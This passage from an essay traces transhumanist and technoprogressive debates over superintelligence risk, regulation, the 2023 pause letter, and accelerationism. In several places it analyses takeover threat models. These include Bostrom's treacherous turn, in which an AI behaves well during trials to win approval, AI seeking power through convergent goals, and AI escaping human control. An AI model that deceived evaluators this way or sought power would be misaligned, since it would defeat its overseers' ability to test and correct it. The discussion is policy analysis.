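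Goertzel wants open development, with code that anyone can read and improve. He admits that a dictator or a terrorist group could copy the code and do terrible things with it, but he bets that they would work more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. He also expects openness to produce several AGIs that keep one another in balance. There would be no such balance if a fast takeoff made a lead of a few months permanent, so his case for openness depends on slow or moderate growth. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the singularity will follow human-level AI quickly.

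His other proposal is harder to reconcile with his dislike of elites. He suggests an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would temporarily police dangerous technologies so that people could approach the singularity at a measured pace. He grants that this would be "a kind of police state", though he hopes for a compassionate one. An AI powerful enough to restrain everyone has to be safe before anyone switches it on, which is the problem Bostrom was writing about.

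Neither man's plan closely resembled how AI was being developed at the time. Goertzel observed that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress, and that there was no sign of a UN project. He thought that nobody, including the president of the United States, could hold the technology back for long. Regulators already struggled to control nuclear weapons, even though these need rare materials and expensive machinery and have few commercial uses.

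Towards the end of the review, Goertzel attributes part of the disagreement to different views of whose interests count and who is supposed to act. Bostrom writes about what humanity as a whole should do for its own sake. On that scale, it may hardly matter whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300. It matters a great deal to Goertzel personally, because he might be alive in 2030 to benefit. A person who thinks only of their own life should want AGI quickly as long as it is more likely to save them than to kill them. Bostrom gave the interests of people now alive much more attention in a 2026 paper. Goertzel adds a third view, which he calls Cosmist, that the spread of life, joy and discovery through the universe matters more than the particulars of present-day humanity. Someone who holds this view may be fairly calm about something better replacing humans, and it is unclear how much of Goertzel's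 optimism depends on it.

### Fuller's charge that the book is "un-transhumanist"

Goertzel thinks Bostrom overstates the danger. Steve Fuller, in an essay that the IEET published in September 2015, objects to Bostrom's whole attitude to danger. Fuller finds Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk only as a threat. Under Max More's proactionary principle, which Goertzel also invokes against the book, Bostrom counts as precautionary because he tries to prevent the worst and pays little attention to what a radical change might make possible.

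Fuller's hero is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation who worked out in detail how people might live after a nuclear war. Fuller argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He proposes preparing for unknown dangers by imagining that some of them have already happened and redesigning society so that it can carry on. He gives the example of the internet, which arose partly because the US Defense Department wanted scientists to stay in contact during an attack, and which proved useful even though the attack never came.

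This is good advice for disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom was writing about extinction, and Fuller's essay turns to smaller catastrophes without showing that superintelligence would cause one of those instead. His evidence from the Cold War is also weak, because one lucky escape is little guide to the odds, and only people who survive a gamble can later praise it. Fuller partly concedes this in his last sentence, where he allows that those who do not survive a great change might judge it differently. Techno-progressives would also ask him who is harmed while everyone else enjoys the opportunity.

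Fuller's more serious complaint is that the paperclip story leaves out the merger of humans and machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks. The story pits humans against an alien machine, as the robot plays of the 1920s did. Transhumanists have long expected the two to blend, through implants and eventually through minds that run on computers. Fuller says Linnaeus named our species for its mind, not its shape, so being human may have only an accidental connection with having an ape's body. If people become the superintelligence, it can hardly wipe them out. He worries more that people adjust their wishes to whatever world seems likely to arrive, because that feels safe.

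Fuller goes too far when he says that Bostrom "refuses to consider" minds outside the human body. Bostrom discusses detailed copies of human brains in *The Superintelligent Will*. He says such a copy might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement made it superintelligent, though the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. In the book he also considers links between brains and computers, but doubts that they will lead to superintelligence before AI does. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, he gives a transhumanist reason for caution, which is that enhancing human intelligence might help people work out how to control AI before the intelligence explosion arrives.

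So the two disagree mainly about what will come first and how much of the human would be left afterwards. Goertzel would like people to merge with their machines, but he reports a difficulty raised by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Computers could eventually do so much more thinking than brains that any mixture of human and machine would have to either hold back its machine part or become, for practical purposes, a machine, with its human part doing perhaps one quadrillionth of the thinking. Fuller could reply that such a being is still human if it grew out of a human mind step by step. But that growth would have to be slow enough for people to keep up with it, and a fast takeoff would not give them time.

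## The Technoprogressive Declaration and the case for democratic control

A small group drafted the Technoprogressive Declaration in Paris on 21 November 2014, during the transhumanist conference TransVision. It called for well-regulated technology and for work against existential risk. Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, lists the drafters as members of the French Transhumanist Association (known as Technoprog), David Wood of the London Futurists, Amon Twyman of Zero State, and himself for the IEET. Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, recalls an evening meeting, "salon style", at which his organisation signed without hesitation. Steve Fuller, who found Bostrom's caution "un-transhumanist" in September 2015, had already signed the declaration by then.

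The declaration suited the conference, whose organisers wanted to discuss how human enhancement could serve social justice. According to The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), the conference was the first international symposium on transhumanism in France, where critics often equated the American movement with extreme free-market politics.

By 18 January 2015, IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) listed seven organisations and 56 individuals as signatories. Natasha Vita-More, who chaired Humanity+, had signed, along with four members of its board, but the association itself had not. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, had also signed. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and Goertzel had not. Their absence may mean little, because people joined by writing to the IEET, but the Declaration lacked the best-known names on either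 side of the superintelligence dispute.

Hughes's history of the movement, *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), suggests why its left wing wanted a separate statement. He writes that left-wing and libertarian transhumanists held together until the financial crisis of 2008. The next year, he says, libertarians and "Singularitarians", who expect the singularity and organise their hopes or fears around it, took over the board of the World Transhumanist Association with the support of the billionaire Peter Thiel. This is a participant's account, since Hughes was on the losing side.

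### What the signatories asked for

The Declaration rests on the claim that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from their constraints. It calls for everyone to have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong access to education. It also calls on governments to spend far more on anti-ageing research and to give everyone access to the resulting treatments. It rejects any distinction between therapy and enhancement, and asks regulators to approve drugs and devices faster. Finally, it seeks alliances with movements for workers, reproductive rights, disability rights, drug-law reform, sexual minorities and digital rights, though it says these movements often ignore what technology could do for them.

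The Technoprogressive Declaration gives much less space to danger. It opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and later warns that technology could worsen both inequality and catastrophic risks. Near the end, the signatories promise to join movements working to reduce existential risks, teach them about emerging threats "they don't yet take seriously", and propose technologies that might help. They add that cooperation between countries can meet natural and man-made threats.

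The Technoprogressive Declaration mentions AI once, alongside robotics, as a cause of job losses. It does not discuss machines escaping human control, although Bostrom had published a book on the subject four months earlier. It names no existential risks and proposes no AI regulator or rules for laboratories.

The Declaration might still apply to a superintelligence as a holder of rights. Its signatories call for rights for "all persons, human or not", which could include a machine with a mind. Participants at TransVision 2017 in Brussels recommitted themselves to the text and added ten clarifications. In one, they offered the rights of personhood to synthetic life forms. They also named superintelligence as one of the well-known aims of transhumanism.

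The drafters thought such machines were possible and could be dangerous. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Hughes (2007) called self-willed, greater-than-human machine minds "very likely" within fifty years and said that people would have to take steps to stop them threatening everyone else. His complaint was about how his fellow transhumanists thought about the prospect.

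### Hopes and fears of the end

Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism: Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, traces transhumanists' belief in progress to the Enlightenment. Christians had expected history to end in the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth, and Enlightenment thinkers turned this into a conviction that humanity would keep improving itself. In his last book, published posthumously in 1795, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that progress would never reverse and that death might one day come only from accidents or very slow decay. He made an exception for a "general cataclysm". Hughes argues that science does not support this confidence. Natural selection has no preferred direction, and humans could die out as many other species have.

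Transhumanists inherited both a faith in progress and a scientific outlook in which humanity might regress or disappear, and the two are hard to reconcile.

Hughes calls the recurring expectation of a transformed world "millennialism". He finds it in many civilisations, and not only in religious ones. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same impulses while claiming to rest on science, the people or the state. Two years later he summarised the chapter as a list of four biases, with examples from the movement:

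- *Over-optimism* is certainty that utopia is coming. Hughes's example is Kurzweil, who gives little weight to predictions that superintelligent machines will treat people badly and expects humans to merge with them.
- *Over-pessimism* is certainty that catastrophe is coming. Hughes gives the example of Hugo de Garis, who was sure that AI would eventually cause "mega-deaths".
- *Fatalism* is the belief that human effort will make no difference. Hughes finds it in both men.
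- *Messianism* is the belief that one person or one action will magically prevent the catastrophe and bring about the utopia. He finds this among some followers of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

In the 2012 article, Hughes calls the institute's work a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a literal *deus ex machina*, and therefore magical thinking. He also explains why libertarians like the singularity. In their view, if technology advances by itself, nobody has to win an election or set up a regulator to get the benefits, and governments are too slow to prevent the harm.

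Hughes worried about this psychology because a small group that believes the end is near may decide that ordinary laws no longer matter. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against technologists, and in 2011 anarchists inspired by him claimed attacks on scientists in several countries. Hughes expected more such attacks, probably against transhumanists.

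### What a resemblance can prove

Yudkowsky had objected to an earlier version of the argument, in which Hughes called the singularity a "techno-Rapture" for alienated technology enthusiasts. In the mailing-list post *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, Yudkowsky (2002) points out that people believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew. A new technology can satisfy an old wish. He says that believers in the singularity give technical reasons, and that a critic has to show those reasons are insufficient before attributing the belief to religious feeling.

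He is right about the logic. The doubling argument, for instance, fails if each doubling of computing speed takes twice as much work as the one before, and facts about medieval prophets have no bearing on whether it does. Similarly, the threat of nuclear annihilation was real even though, as Hughes himself notes, it energised religious and secular apocalyptic movements during the Cold War.

The resemblance does make the fears of many clever people weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a community of technology enthusiasts has a 90% chance of coming to fear superintelligence if the danger is real. If they are prone to stories about the end of the world, the chance might be 75% even if there is no danger. Someone who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real, and then learned of the community's fear, should raise that estimate only to about 12%. If the community were not prone to such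 stories, and had only a 10% chance of becoming afraid when there was no danger, the estimate should rise to 50%. Hughes therefore gives outsiders a reason not to defer to the worried or the hopeful, but not a reason to ignore either side's arguments.

This doesn't refute his considered claim, which is modest. According to the abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, knowing the biases helps people separate "grounded assessments of catastrophic risks" from psychological and cultural baggage. But a list of biases is no substitute for the assessment itself, and Kurzweil's admirers and de Garis's can use the list against each other.

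The charge of messianism depends most on how AI develops. If AI improves very fast and the first superintelligence keeps its original goals, a handful of programmers would decide a great deal, however grandiose that sounds. Hughes's charge assumes that improvement will be slow and that they won't have this power, but he doesn't argue for this in these essays. His charge of fatalism is stronger, because people who think nothing can change the outcome will not look for anything that might. Yudkowsky agreed with him on this point. He answered the charge that the singularity required no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?"

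### Public regulation or rule by experts

Hughes makes his political argument in a companion essay, *Problems of Transhumanism: Liberal Democracy vs. Technocratic Absolutism* (2010), which starts from John Stuart Mill's view that people generally know their own interests better than their rulers do. Many Enlightenment thinkers instead put their hopes in enlightened monarchs, who could reorganise society on rational lines without first persuading the peasants. Hughes thinks some transhumanists have placed similar hopes in machines.

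Hughes's main example is Yudkowsky, who had written in 2008 that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. The money would go towards a friendly AI that acted on people's better-informed wishes, an idea he had proposed in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition". Hughes compares the scheme to Leninism. A Leninist party also claims to know the true interests of the masses and treats dissenters as mistaken about what they really want.

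Michael Anissimov, another supporter of the project, answered that power corrupts humans because evolution made them favour their allies and punish their enemies, but that engineers could build an AI with no selfish motives. Hughes reports this argument without refuting it. If Bostrom is right about convergent goals, however, a machine could seek power without evolved selfishness. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right before giving it authority, because they might be unable to remove it from power later.

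Hughes is gentler with Bostrom, who had argued that humanity might need a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom thought it could prevent wars and arms races, and stop competition from pushing human evolution in directions people would regret. Hughes acknowledges that the singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship or a machine, and he shares the wish for stronger global institutions.

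Dale Carrico, who gave techno-progressivism its democratic meaning, was much harsher. On his blog, *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2008), he counted constant talk of existential risk among the familiar methods of "reactionary and authoritarian fearmongering". In his view, people who say they must save the world, and that the majority is too ignorant to help, will end up defending rule by experts. Hughes saw the same temptation, but he wanted elected governments to deal with existential risk so that nobody could use it as an excuse to bypass them.

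Hughes did not want to abandon dangerous technologies either. In December 2009 the IEET published an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, later one of transhumanism's best-known critics, who argued that technology was rapidly increasing humanity's power to destroy itself. Torres still thought that trying to give up technological development would be more dangerous than continuing it. Hughes agreed with much of this but called it "rational capitulationism" and considered it too bleak to inspire anybody.

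Goertzel and Bostrom were closer to Hughes at that time than their later quarrel suggests. All three voted for the 2009 revision of the Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom had urged the board to adopt. The 1998 text had warned against "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" as well as extinction. The 2009 text dropped the warning about technophobia and prohibitions and called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".

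Hughes defends democracy and expects it to grow stronger as cognitive enhancement, helpful AI and better communication make citizens better able to know and pursue their interests. He also thinks technoprogressives can win majorities. But he admits he would be tempted by an enlightened machine despot if he could convince himself it was the only way forward. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, called him a "lukewarm defender" of liberal democracy.

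A more serious gap concerns what a regulator would do. IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), a summary of Hughes's Paris talk, describes the purpose of regulation as "safety and efficacy", the terms in which agencies judge medicines. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a machine might behave well during a trial because it expects approval, which a medicine cannot do, so trials would not be enough. Democracies also do much of their best work by correcting mistakes after the event, as when voters dismiss a government or parliament repeals a law. Superintelligence could leave nobody to make the correction, so officials would have to act on disputed forecasts before any harm was visible. This does not favour rule by experts, who face the same forecasts with less accountability, but it means that democratic control needs a technical method as well as a mandate.

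### What the members thought

Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association, which then had about 5,000 members, in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Left-wing respondents outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and 16% of respondents in 2007 described themselves as technoprogressive. The 2005 and 2007 surveys also asked whether multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system, and a third of respondents did not say that it was. That third may include people who were unsure, so it does not show how many wanted rule by experts, let alone by machines.

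More than nine in ten respondents in 2007 expected human progress to come from human accomplishment, not divine intervention. This is consistent with Hughes's theory, because he thinks religious patterns of thought can outlive belief in God.

Hughes reports only one result on AI: a minority of transhumanists expected the singularity by 2050. He gives no percentage for this, and no figures on extinction, losing control of machines or restricting research. General claims about what transhumanists think of the danger therefore rest mostly on the writings of prominent people, and the membership may have been less excited about superintelligence than its leaders.

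### The IEET's programme in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after Paris, the IEET rewrote its programme for a different political situation. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which followed the US election of November 2024, Hughes describes a plan he was developing with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. They want a "militant, redistributive social democracy", with progressive taxation, action against monopolies and a basic income that starts small and grows as machines replace workers. They also want governments to build large projects again, from housing to high-speed rail, so that voters regain faith in democracy.

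AI now has a section of its own. Hughes argues that companies built large language models on the collective labour of billions of people, who deserve a say in how these models work and a share of the profits. He considers the European Union's rules a good start, and would add experiments in which the public owns the most powerful models or the state regulates them as utilities.

The spring 2026 newsletter, IEET (2026), shows some of these ideas moving into electoral politics. It lists basic income, progressive taxes, the democratisation of AI and sovereign wealth funds as proposals from three American politicians it calls technoprogressive: congressman Ro Khanna and candidates Alex Bores and Jason Poulos. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which could hold shares in AI companies and use the returns for the public. Hughes was promoting "universal basic compute", a guaranteed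 share of computing power for everyone. The IEET and the London Futurists scheduled a conference for September 2026 to draw up a global policy agenda.

Superintelligence is a minor part of the programme, and the IEET's published demands are mostly about who owns AI and who gets the money. Hughes names AI risk, along with bioweapons and nuclear weapons, as a reason for stronger transnational institutions, but he does not describe their powers. In the same document he lists artificial general intelligence among the "moonshot opportunities" that deserve public support, as he does reversing ageing and exploring space. In 2026 the IEET advertised a public discussion between Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits on AI and existential risk, and recommended a forum on the subject convened by Senator Bernie Sanders.

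Those demands could still affect the risk. A public owner has less need to beat competitors to market and might accept a delay that shareholders would not. But states can also race each other, and a publicly owned machine with the wrong goals is no safer than a private one. Sovereign wealth funds could even increase the risk, because citizens who draw an income from AI companies have a reason to vote against slowing those companies down, much as people in an oil-producing state may resist limits on drilling.

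### Five camps and a case for alignment

*Transhumanism and AI: Toward Prosperity or Extinction?*, a technoprogressive essay written after the release of ChatGPT, focuses on the danger of extinction and sorts transhumanist opinion into five camps.

| Position | Examples in the essay |
|---|---|
| The existential risk is low or absent, and the benefits are large | Ben Goertzel |
| The risk is high but worth taking | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic |
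| Machines may rightly succeed humanity | The novelist Isaac Asimov; Larry Page, co-founder of Google |
| Technology should advance as fast as possible | The investor Marc Andreessen |
| Developers should slow down or stop | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The scheme is useful, but some people don't fit it well. The author suspects that those in the first camp often either don't know the field of AI safety or reject it. Goertzel must know the field, since he had answered Bostrom's book at length. Bostrom is an odd choice for the last camp, because he took Bill Joy's fears seriously without accepting Joy's call to give up the technology. Several of the others are better known as businessmen than as transhumanists.

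The camps are also defined by different questions. Some are defined by how likely a catastrophe is, another by whether human survival matters most, and others by how fast progress should be. A person could fit two camps by thinking the risk low and wanting the fastest possible progress. None of the five is defined by who should control AI, the question Hughes and the IEET care about most.

The essay mainly argues against relying on human enhancement for protection, a surprising position for a transhumanist. The French writer Laurent Alexandre wants people to enhance themselves so that they can compete with AI for jobs. The essay argues that they would lose, because software needs no sleep and can copy itself, and that there is no reason to compete anyway. When farmers got tractors, society reorganised the work instead of enhancing people to compete with the machines, and it could do so again.

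Elon Musk's company Neuralink develops brain implants, partly in the hope that people can merge with AI and keep up with it. The author objects that AI will probably surpass humans before the implants are common, and that a hostile superintelligence might hack them. Both plans also pressure people who prefer to remain as they are, whereas technoprogressives want enhancement to be a free choice.

Yudkowsky's proposal is different, since he hopes more intelligent humans could solve the problem of controlling AI. The author objects only to the timing, because raising a genetically enhanced generation takes decades and Yudkowsky himself doubts that gene editing in adults will work soon enough. The essay concludes that people should focus on designing AI that agrees with human values.

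This is a good argument against waiting for enhancement, but the objection about timing applies to alignment too. Nobody has shown that researchers will solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence. If alignment takes longer, choosing it over enhancement will not save anyone unless developers also slow down.

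## The 2023 dispute over pausing or accelerating AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Companies were now competing publicly to build ever more general systems, though nobody had built a superintelligence, and particular laboratories could now decide to slow down. By the end of May, two groups had published short statements of alarm, and transhumanists had a specific proposal to accept or reject.

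### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, include every key developer, and be imposed by governments if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, so that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work on AI could continue.

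Much of the rest of the letter resembled a techno-progressive programme. The signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political upheaval. They also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether machines replace human work and human minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which has 31,810 signatures by the institute's count. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He argued that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and that a laboratory might pass that point without noticing.

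The second statement, published on 30 May, is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They agreed that the world should treat extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers added a preamble explaining that people found it difficult to voice such concerns. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes the preamble as more than twice as long as the statement. The statement proposes no measures, so the executives who signed it were able to continue training AI models.

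In September, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had not led to a halt. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised it, said that he had not expected it to stop the companies and that a "race to the bottom" kept executives from stopping. In 2025 his institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and in March 2026 it published a declaration against replacing people with AI in ever more roles.

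### More's argument that delay also kills

Max More called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) summarises his essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". More argued that people have wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries, so anyone predicting another should offer strong evidence. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. He also expected China and Russia to ignore a halt and perhaps use it to get ahead. He feared a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while training stops, so that the first laboratory to resume makes one large jump instead of several small ones.

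More's most distinctively transhumanist objection is that a moratorium could hold back medical research and life extension. Ageing and disease kill people every day, and advanced AI could help researchers find treatments sooner. If a government delays the AI, it delays the treatments, and some people who would otherwise have received them in time will die. Under his proactionary principle, a regulator has to count those deaths as seriously as the deaths that the AI might cause. Regulators tend to overlook deaths caused by delay because they can never name the victims.

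If a pause on AI delays medical progress, the harm is enormous to a transhumanist who thinks medicine can defeat ageing, but small to someone who accepts ageing as natural. Goertzel puts deaths from age-related disease at roughly 130,000 a day, or about 24 million over a six-month pause.

But that figure measures the harm of the pause only if the pause would delay treatments by six months. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Scientists could have gone on using GPT-4 itself and specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In the same essay, More said that he favoured special-purpose AI over general AI, and the halt would largely have left special-purpose AI alone. His argument is much stronger against a ban lasting decades. The hardware overhang also grows with the length of the halt, and chips don't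 improve very much in six months.

More doubted the danger as well. He thought there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so no single one could take over. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger party will trade when it could take what it wants. Competing AIs might restrain one another, or they might harm the people caught between them, as competing empires did.

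### Wood on adding up the risks

More followed this with a second essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". David Wood, who had helped to draft the Technoprogressive Declaration, replied on his blog in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He objects first that More leaves only two choices, to stop out of fear or to hurry towards the benefits. He compares humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can take the time to look for a better crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or jumping in.

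His second objection is about arithmetic. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI must be really intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable and unique, and it must have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight are necessary, their probabilities multiply, and at 50% each the chance of catastrophe is only 0.4%.

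Wood answers that catastrophe has many possible causes. Somebody may misconfigure or hack an AI, its makers may not have foreseen the conditions it operates in, or several AIs may interact unexpectedly. The probabilities of separate routes add up instead of multiplying. If there are four independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, slightly less than the 20% that addition gives.

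A careful estimate uses both methods, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route and then combining the routes. Wood expects catastrophe to come from adverse developments in two or more areas together, so his scenarios also involve some multiplication. But he is right that Krishnan's list leaves out a lot. An AI does not have to be unique, because several could do the damage together, and it does not have to deceive anyone if nobody can stop it.

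In his reply, More admits that he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and says that adding makes "a lot of sense" across the whole range of AI risks. He still thinks a list of obstacles is mostly the right way to assess the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone. He also rejects the charge of binary thinking. He says he would exempt AI companies from liability if he wanted speed above all else, but he wants to hold both makers and users accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance.

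Wood and More disagree about regulation. Wood distinguishes "harm", which is local and which people can learn from, from "ruin", which is global. He would let companies make mistakes that cause harm but have regulators take much more care over risks of ruin. More replies that it is easy to say regulation could be better, but agencies have their own incentives and industries capture them. He gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example and opposes a central department of AI.

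More has plenty of evidence for that worry, but liability is suited only to what Wood calls "harm", not to "ruin". A company pays damages after the harm, to people who are alive to claim them. An insurer might refuse in advance to cover a reckless laboratory, but no insurer could pay for the end of humanity. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a very large disaster from a total one.

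Wood still wants to steer the technology, and his London Futurists joined the IEET in planning its September 2026 conference. More has changed his forecasts somewhat, but not his position on regulation. Prisco, a fellow veteran of the Extropians list, reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More has become more cautious about the near future and doubts that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More was still arguing at a Humanity+ event in January 2026 that too much caution does existential harm of its own. If he is right about language models, pausing them would lead to fewer deaths than his 2023 essay suggests, but it would also prevent less danger.

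### Goertzel wants to open AI up

Ben Goertzel also opposed the pause, although he disliked the way OpenAI was releasing its products. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argues that the Future of Life Institute targeted the wrong technology. A language model trained on the whole Web looks general because it has examples of nearly everything people do and can combine them, but in his view it cannot go far beyond those examples. A model trained only on music written before 1900 and asked to combine West African rhythms with classical harmony might produce a "polyrhythmic Mozart", but it would never produce music like Duke Ellington's. He predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would have the same limit.

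He therefore saw no emergency. He compared stopping a technology to suppressing speech, which democracies accept only in extreme cases. He would ban a language model that reliably turned its users into murderers, but not one that "might eventually serve as the seed of something dangerous". He also thought a halt would let China overtake the United States and would do nothing for workers in poorer countries, who might lose their jobs long before anyone offered them a basic income.

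Two of Goertzel's arguments conflict. He cites the deaths from ageing and quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who says that people may die if we build AGI but will certainly die if we don't. But the letter would have paused language models, which Goertzel insists cannot become AGI. He even says that a halt might speed up AGI if companies moved their best engineers to other approaches, though he doubts they would. If he is right about language models, a six-month pause would cause very few of those deaths. They would count against a ban on AGI itself, which Yudkowsky wanted.

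Prisco and More both count AI's help with mathematical proofs among the wonders of the present. That help is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's claim that language models only vary what they have read. He made an exception for any radically different design that OpenAI might release under the "GPT" label. Companies have since added new kinds of training and tools to their models, and much of the dispute is now about whether these changes make them a different design.

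Instead of a pause, Goertzel proposed that open and decentralised projects should overtake the large companies. He leads one such project, SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017 to run AI across many computers without a central owner, so he has a stake in the proposal. Like techno-progressives, he wants democratic governance of the technology, but he expects it to come more from networks of users than from parliaments. As in 2015, he also believed that superintelligence would follow AGI within a few years, which would leave open developers very little time to check whether their AGI was as compassionate as he hopes. He had not changed his mind by late 2025, when he published a reply to Yudkowsky's latest warnings.

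### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any such restraint. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he dismissed the idea of a murderous AI as superstition (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

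This doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require an AI to be alive or have feelings. A chess program is not alive, but it will defend its king because losing the king means losing the game.

Andreessen made a better point about motives, borrowing the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. He argued that some people who want AI regulation are sincere, while others run large AI companies and would like rules that keep smaller rivals out. This is a real danger, and More would agree. But an investor in AI companies can also profit from having no rules, so the same question about motives applies to opponents of regulation.

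Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep living standards rising because the other two run out. Like the Extropians, he trusts markets to produce new technology better than any planner could. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", which reinvests its gains and speeds up. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology causes.

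Applied to AI, this becomes More's argument about the harm of delay, but without his weighing of that harm against the risks of going ahead. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had its development not been blocked, are "a form of murder". By that standard, a medicines agency that requires trials of a new drug commits murder when patients the drug would have saved die during the trials. The Technoprogressive Declaration also called for faster approval out of concern for such patients, but it still supported having an agency because untested drugs can kill people too.

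Andreessen's manifesto lists existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and social responsibility among its enemies. He also sees no need for the redistribution that techno-progressives want, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the makers of a new technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates and everyone else gets the rest. Even if this is correct, the gains are averaged over society as a whole and don't help a translator who has lost their job. The Declaration proposes a guaranteed income for people in that position. Andreessen rejects a basic income because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals" kept by the state.

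He also names two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, among the movement's patron saints. E/acc holds that AI should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) describes how the press revealed in December 2023 that one of the founders, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the hardware company Extropic. The company's name recalls the Extropians, and e/acc shares their trust in spontaneous order.

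Verdon and his co-founder based their case on physics. Living things capture energy from their surroundings and disperse it as heat. Some physicists think matter tends to organise itself into structures that do this well, and Verdon's group saw life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples. On this view, a civilisation that builds AI and uses more energy is following a tendency of the universe, and anyone trying to stop it is wasting their effort. The founders added that they had no particular loyalty to biological forms of intelligence.

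Even if the physics is right, it doesn't establish what people should want, since a forest fire also disperses energy very efficiently. Campaigning for acceleration is also unnecessary if nobody can prevent it. The founders' lack of loyalty to biology also separates them from Andreessen, who insists that the techno-capital machine serves people. Someone content for machines to succeed humanity has no reason to count human extinction as a failure, which leaves a democratic regulator little to negotiate with them about.

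Some critics consider the dispute less significant than its participants do. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argues that accelerationists have almost the same vision of the future as effective altruists, who issue many of the warnings about extinction. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both philosophies as a thin cover for what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway. The first claim may well be true without making the dispute trivial, since people who want the same future can still disagree about whether pursuing it risks extinction.

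Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024, and his firm then helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI. In November 2025 the committee named its first target, Alex Bores, whom the IEET counts as a technoprogressive. Verdon has focused on Extropic, which builds chips meant to run AI on much less energy.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

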